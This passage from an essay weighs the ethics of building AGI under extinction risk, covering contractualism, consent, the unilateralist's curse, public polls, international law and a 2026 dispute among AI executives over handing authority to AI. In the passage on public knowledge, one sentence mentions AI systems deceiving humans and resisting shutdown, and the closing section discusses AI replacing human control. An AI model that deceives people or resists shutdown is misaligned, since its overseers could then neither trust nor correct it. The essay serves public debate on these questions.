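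Some people would lose even from a launch that carried no risk, for example if AGI took their jobs and its cures never reached them. The builders can't tell these people that the project was in their interests. Not knowing in advance who would lose is a weak excuse, as Rüger shows by imagining a clinic that tests every child to find the 1,000 for whom a vaccine won't work, and then loses the results. Once the results are lost, the ex ante view permits the vaccine, though the same children are doomed. Frick allows ignorance as a justification only if finding out would cost more than anyone could fairly be expected to spend. A company that could easily study who would lose from AGI, and chose not to, would not meet that condition.

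### Parents, children and people who would rather not gamble

Expected years of life leave out much of what people care about. Suppose a mother has 40 years left and her two children have 70 each. If success adds 20 years to every life, she could accept a risk of up to 33% counting only her own years, but only 25% if she cares about each child's years as much as her own. Bostrom replies that concern for relatives roughly cancels out. That may be right for the population as a whole, because her children's concern for her raises the risk they could accept. But the mother's own limit is still lower, and a contractualist has to justify the launch to her.

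Others care most about humanity's survival. With only 20 extra years on offer, someone who valued that survival as much as 400 years of her own life would accept a risk of just 4%. It is less clear whether she can use this as an objection, because Scanlon excludes objections based only on how good or bad the world would be. But the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that many pursuits, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would lose much of their point if humanity were about to die out, so someone who has spent her life on such work has a personal reason to object.

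Contractualists ask what people in a given position generally have reason to want, so they can keep one person's very unusual preferences from blocking everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path but gains nothing from air travel because he rejects modern technology. It suggests that he can't reasonably object to the small risk of falling debris, because he too benefits from living in a society where people may pursue their own goals. This reasoning doesn't extend to a 10% risk of death, and wanting one's children to survive is not an unusual preference.

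The children can't choose whether to take the gamble, but the patients in Frick's vaccine cases are children too, and their guardians may choose for them. Those children will die if nobody acts, whereas a healthy ten-year-old may have 70 years ahead of her. An operation with a 10% risk of killing her today and a 90% chance of adding 20 years to her life would raise her life expectancy from 70 years to 81, yet few parents would agree to it. One good reason to refuse is that she could decide for herself at 18, with almost all of the benefit still available. Waiting eight years to launch AGI would give her the same opportunity. A child with a fatal disease might not live that long, so her guardian would have reason to want an earlier launch.

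Scanlon's point about organ donation shows a gap in the reply from each person's interests. It might be reasonable for someone to give up the right to keep her own organs in return for a claim on other people's, but equally reasonable for someone else to refuse. When both choices are reasonable, people have a further reason to want to choose for themselves rather than have one rule laid down for everybody. One person might likewise reasonably accept a 10% risk from AGI while her neighbour reasonably refuses it, and a launch would impose the first person's choice on the second. But a permanent ban would impose the second person's choice on the first, so the argument is about who should decide and doesn't show that we should refuse the gamble.

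### When everyone dies together

A launch that killed everyone would differ from Transplant, because nobody would gain from anyone else's death. The same people would face the danger and might receive the cure, so Nozick's objection that one person is being used for others is weaker, at least if the benefits would be widely shared.

The ex post view makes a gamble with everyone's life look fairer than a project that is certain to kill some people. A 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a random 10% of people put each person at the same risk, so the two are equivalent on the ex ante view. The certain deaths are harder to justify on the ex post view, because about 800 million people would die while the rest enjoyed the benefits, whereas the gamble has a 90% chance of killing nobody. Yet Jones notes that many people find the chance of extinction worse.

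Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) that a contractualist can't object to extinction on the grounds that it would prevent future lives or end civilisation. People who never exist can't object to anything, and the end of civilisation does not in itself harm any individual. She accepts only two kinds of reason against causing extinction, which are that existing people would suffer physically or die, and that they would suffer psychologically. Extinction through AI would clearly be wrong for the first reason if people could reasonably reject the risk. The second is similar to Nozick's point about fear. Beard and Kaczmarek note in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2020) that Frick also denies that people can have an interest in being brought into existence, although he and Finneron-Burns both think that causing extinction would be wrong for other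 reasons.

*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska 2025) supports a similar conclusion, although it isn't about extinction. In one example, you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at a person, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. The chance of killing somebody is the same, but Zameska argues that you should destroy the box. Contractualism requires us to justify what we do to actual people, and if you fire the revolver and the box turns out to be empty, you will have risked a real person's life for nobody's sake. Everyone now alive is like the person in front of the revolver, while those who will be born only if humanity survives are more like the possible person in the box. On this view, they can't outweigh the living, whether as a reason for caution or for speed.

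Even without counting future people, some of us have a reason to find extinction worse. The same risk to each person can mean very different risks to a family. The table compares the two cases for a family of three.

| | 10% of people certain to die, at random | 10% chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that at least one of the family dies | 27% | 10% |
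| Chance that the whole family dies | 0.1% | 10% |

A mother who could not bear to lose any of her children should prefer the gamble with everyone's life, but a mother who wants above all for at least one of them to live has a strong reason to prefer the other case, since the gamble makes it 100 times as likely that the whole family will die. Each mother would be objecting on her own behalf, so contractualism can take these objections into account, but a model that includes only each individual's risk of death leaves them out.

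Contractualism also leaves room for other kinds of reasons, since Scanlon offers it as an account of what people owe to each other, not of everything that matters. Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that this gives us a reason to keep it going, even though nobody is harmed by not being born. On that view, a launch that was justifiable to every living person could still be wrong because it risked humanity's survival.

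## Consent and the right to decide

Even if building AGI were a good gamble for every living person, that would not by itself entitle a company to take it for them. Häggström describes a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, but asks his passengers first. Häggström points out that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be putting at risk.

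Suppose instead that the driver's three passengers have eaten poisonous mushrooms, the hospital is across the canal, and jumping it gives each of them the best chance of survival. He should still ask them first, because the lives are theirs, and a passenger who would rather wait can get out of the car. People who object to AGI have no such way to avoid its risks, which makes it more important to ask them but also much harder to say what should happen if some refuse.

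### Why medical consent does not transfer

Doctors face a similar choice with one patient at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how, during the twentieth century, the duty to get a patient's informed consent replaced the assumption that the doctor knows best. A surgeon may be right that an operation is the patient's best chance, but the patient can still refuse it. Bostrom's comparison of AGI to risky surgery leaves out the need for the patient's consent.

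If AGI needed the same kind of consent, one refusal would stop it. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that all eight billion would agree is about 1 in 3,000. Häggström discusses a dilemma raised by Hansson. Giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, including most of the technology that has made people richer. But anything less leaves some people unable to opt out, so Hansson thinks it should not be called informed consent.

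Informed consent to AGI is also difficult because estimates of the risk vary so widely. A surgeon can usually tell a patient roughly how many people die from an operation. With advanced AI, some people put the risk below 1%, while others, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Patients also mostly accept or refuse an operation that doctors have already planned, whereas people who have to live with AGI might also want a say in how fast companies build it, what it may do and who shares the profits.

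A lack of unanimous consent can't be enough to make building AGI wrong, because airports and power stations are also built without it, and building them would then be wrong too. Developers would still need some other form of permission.

### What could take the place of consent

Doctors operate on unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree if they could. A developer might say the same about AGI, that people would accept it if they understood the numbers. This kind of hypothetical consent is reasonable for someone in a coma, but most adults can answer for themselves. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the example of a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. Nobody may take it from him for $100 on Wednesday because of what he would have agreed to on Monday. Hypothetical consent can show that an offer was reasonable,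 but it can't override a refusal. (Contractualism also asks what people could reasonably reject, but as a test of right and wrong, not as a replacement for their permission.)

Future generations can't give or refuse consent to AGI. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, considers whether their presumed consent matters for changes to inherited genes, and concludes that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict such changes. If he is right, both defenders and opponents of AGI should argue from what would be good or bad for future people rather than from what they would agree to.

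A vote is closer to real consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he accuses Bostrom of elitism for not mentioning consent. His earlier paper calls for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. A fair vote gives the losers a reason to accept the result, because their votes counted as much as anyone's. But it doesn't account for how much each voter has at stake. If a launch were good for the old and bad for the young, nine old people could outvote one young person and risk her life. Democracies protect some rights from majority votes for this reason.

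No institution could hold a world vote on AGI, so governments would have to decide. They already license medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. They can hire experts, demand companies' test results and change the rules when the evidence changes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives increasingly think they can't safely slow down on their own and are urging governments and others to impose restraint.

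But a government answers only to its own citizens, and some governments barely answer to them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes putting an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. About a fifth of the world's people live in those two countries, and only the Americans can vote their government out. The council would be kept small so that it could act quickly. Elections are also a weak safeguard here, because voters usually punish a government after it has made a mistake, and nobody could do that after human extinction.

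Others would leave the choice to companies and their customers. In Borel and Rothschild's podcast *Should Companies Decide Our Tech Future?* (2025), the writer Greg Beato says that companies should "absolutely" decide. The episode opens with Altman telling a Senate hearing that it would be "disastrous" if companies needed the government's approval in advance, and that people would turn to better products from elsewhere. Sales show that customers want a product, but paying for a chatbot does not mean agreeing to a risk of extinction, and people who never use one face the same risk.

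### When any one developer can go ahead

Even a developer who cares only about the common good has a reason not to act on its own calculation. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that if any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

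Suppose the true risk from AGI is 43%, and building it is worthwhile only if the risk is below 33%. Five companies estimate the risk at 25%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 65%. The estimates average 43%, and four of the companies would wait, but the one that estimated 25% launches. This can happen even if no company is selfish or biased.

If each company has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of *N* companies goes ahead is:

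1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With five companies and a *p* of 20%, this is 67%. The table compares rules for making the decision, assuming that each company is also 20% likely to mistake a good project for a harmful one.

| Rule for the five companies | A harmful project goes ahead | A good project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can go ahead | 67% | 0.03% |
| A majority must agree | 6% | 6% |
| All must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

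The last row shows why giving everyone a veto is a bad rule, even if people use it only for the common good. The most pessimistic person decides, and with eight billion people instead of five, someone would veto any given project.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that actors in this position first share their evidence and then, if they still disagree, defer to a majority vote or to existing laws. An actor who can't consult the others should go ahead only if the project's benefits seem to outweigh its harms by a wide margin. But a vote among AI companies would be skewed, because people who thought AGI was too dangerous mostly did not start companies to build it. Bostrom and colleagues mention this problem and suggest that everyone affected might have a moral claim to vote.

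In practice, the companies read the same research and hire from one another, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. This makes the curse weaker than the table suggests, but it makes a majority vote among the companies less reliable.

History gives a better reason for doubt. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, lists people who did a great deal of good by defying the majority, such as Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their principle might not have made history better overall. But doctors could have stopped washing their hands if Semmelweis had been wrong, while a company that was wrong about superintelligence might not be able to undo the mistake.

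### What the public says

Nobody has held a vote on AGI, but pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans and Britons about AI. Most Americans want it to develop more slowly, according to Gallup and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that a bill to ban superintelligence is popular among voters, although The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* suggests that only a minority see a high risk of extinction. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* reports similar support for a ban in Britain. The most detailed survey is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which defined "superhuman AI" for respondents before asking about it.

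| Poll | People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | US adults | Is there a high risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? | Yes 33% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Do you support a bill to pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently? | Support 68%, oppose 25% |
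| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | Never 30%, only once confirmed safe and controllable 34% |
| Gallup | US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | Yes 80%, put speed first 9%, unsure 11% |
| YouGov, 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should "smarter-than-human" AI be banned? | Yes 60% |

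GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that the results of AI surveys depend heavily on how the questions are framed. In the same month that 68% of voters supported a ban on superintelligence, a YouGov poll of 2,051 American adults found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). These results are compatible, because a person can want chatbots and not superintelligence, but quoting only one would give the wrong impression. Campaigners were also involved in some of the surveys. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, published the Bryson Gillette survey results, and ControlAI, a British group that campaigns for strict rules, worked with YouGov.

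In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% of respondents thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop "expert-level AI", which is close to AGI. Only 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22% thought it was a bad one. Bostrom's highest break-even risks depend on ending ageing, so a good many people do not want the benefit that is supposed to justify the risk. On the question of who should decide whether and how to develop such AI, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations.

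Polls in the United States and Britain can't show whether a majority of humanity would agree to AGI, because only about 5% of the world's people live in those two countries. People in poorer countries, who die younger and might have more to gain, could see the matter differently.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short public appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Some of the signatories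 otherwise have little in common, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* shows.

Under the Statement, no expected benefit is large enough to lift the ban by itself. A superintelligence that was safe but that most people did not want, or one that was popular but dangerous, would meet only one of the two conditions. The Statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, how much public support counts as strong, or which country's public has to give it. If Americans were in favour and Indians were against, each side could cite the Statement in its favour. The ban would also continue if scientists never agreed, so a stubborn minority of experts could have something close to a veto.

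### Whether developers need to ask

Inventors have rarely asked for the public's permission. Nobody voted on the printing press, electricity or the internet, and nervous voters might have rejected some inventions that later did a lot of good. But people could see what those inventions did and then regulate them, which may not be possible with superintelligence. People have also sometimes held back a technology while they decided whether or how to proceed. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to open a finished nuclear power station. Bostrom and colleagues describe how American microbiologists stopped some of their own work on recombinant DNA in 1974, until a conference at Asilomar the following year agreed on safety guidelines.

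Another worry is that most people know little about AI. In King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026), a survey of 2,000 people in the United Kingdom, between a quarter and a third answered "don't know" when asked whether AI was good for them, their country or humanity. Knowing more might make people more cautious. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 79% of those who scored highest on a quiz about AI's present abilities thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. But people earned points on the quiz for knowing that AI can deceive humans and resist being shut down, so their scores partly reflected whether they had heard alarming news about AI. People who work in AI were more likely than most to support unrestricted development. Better information would probably change some minds, but the direction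 is unclear. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people question experts over several weekends before voting, would test this better than a poll.

The most serious difficulty is that refusing to build AGI also leads to deaths. A cancer patient whom an early launch might have saved did not consent to a ban either. Whether or not humanity builds AGI, some people will die because of a choice they opposed.

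Still, there is some reason to require more agreement for launching AGI than for waiting. Most people think that those who need help have a weaker claim to it when helping would endanger others. A patient who needs part of someone's liver, for example, can ask a healthy stranger for it but can't make the stranger accept a 10% risk of death. This reason is not decisive, because many people also accept that ambulances may endanger pedestrians by speeding. But lawmakers make that rule, not ambulance companies, and lawmakers answer to both pedestrians and patients.

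### The right to life

International law may require governments to protect people from this risk whether or not a majority asks them to. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) bases this argument on the right to life, which appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and other treaties. The right places no direct duty on private companies, so OpenAI or Anthropic could not violate it by launching AGI. But it forbids states to take life arbitrarily and also gives them a positive duty to protect life from threats that others create.

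The three legal scholars argue that this duty covers uncertain, distant dangers. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, says that a state can violate the right to life by failing to act on a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. In a case against Australia, it considered a danger from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. Druzin and colleagues conclude from such rulings, and from the precautionary principle in environmental law, that states must assess the existential risk from AI and regulate its development. The duty also extends to harm that crosses borders, so in theory the United States has this duty to people in Kenya who can't vote in its elections.

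Extending the argument from pollution to AGI is open to challenge. The committee endorsed precaution for environmental damage, not for technology in general, and lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle applies outside environmental and health law. The European Court of Human Rights has in some cases required a "real and immediate" risk to life. Even if a court accepted the argument, states would have considerable freedom in how to meet their duty, and a licensing system might be enough.

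The right to life can also support building AI. The committee lists life-threatening diseases among the dangers states should address, and UNESCO encourages governments to use AI to improve health. Druzin and colleagues reply that no legitimate goal could justify humanity's extinction. That is true, but states have to decide about a *risk* of extinction, and the law does not specify how large a risk would be disproportionate to a cure for cancer. The argument therefore gives stronger support to the claim that governments may not leave the decision to companies than to any particular decision governments might make.

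### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should let AI make decisions for them. It began with posts by Altman and Alexandr Wang, who is in charge of AI at Meta. Altman said that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to give up all control over their future to get it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Wang wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Axios then reported that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei believe humans will and should safely give up authority to superintelligent systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*.

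Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted this. In the post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he distinguished between an AI that governs people and one that does a specific job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is sensible, but it may be hard to maintain if AI systems take over thousands of such jobs, including some government work. The Straits Times reports that he predicted in 2024 that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would give orders to humans.

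All three men say humans should stay in charge, but that leaves open which humans. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley quoted by Common Dreams, noted that Wang neither promised that Meta would slow down nor said the government should force it to. Fithian wants democratic governments, not the industry, to set the agenda.

Amodei's own reasoning supports Fithian. Amodei compares government by AI to autocracy, and argues that even if autocrats made better decisions, people should not give up self-determination to get them. By the same reasoning, a company that judged the risks of AGI better than the public did would not gain the right to decide for the public. Amodei calls for democratic control of AI, but so far Anthropic has decided by itself when to slow down.
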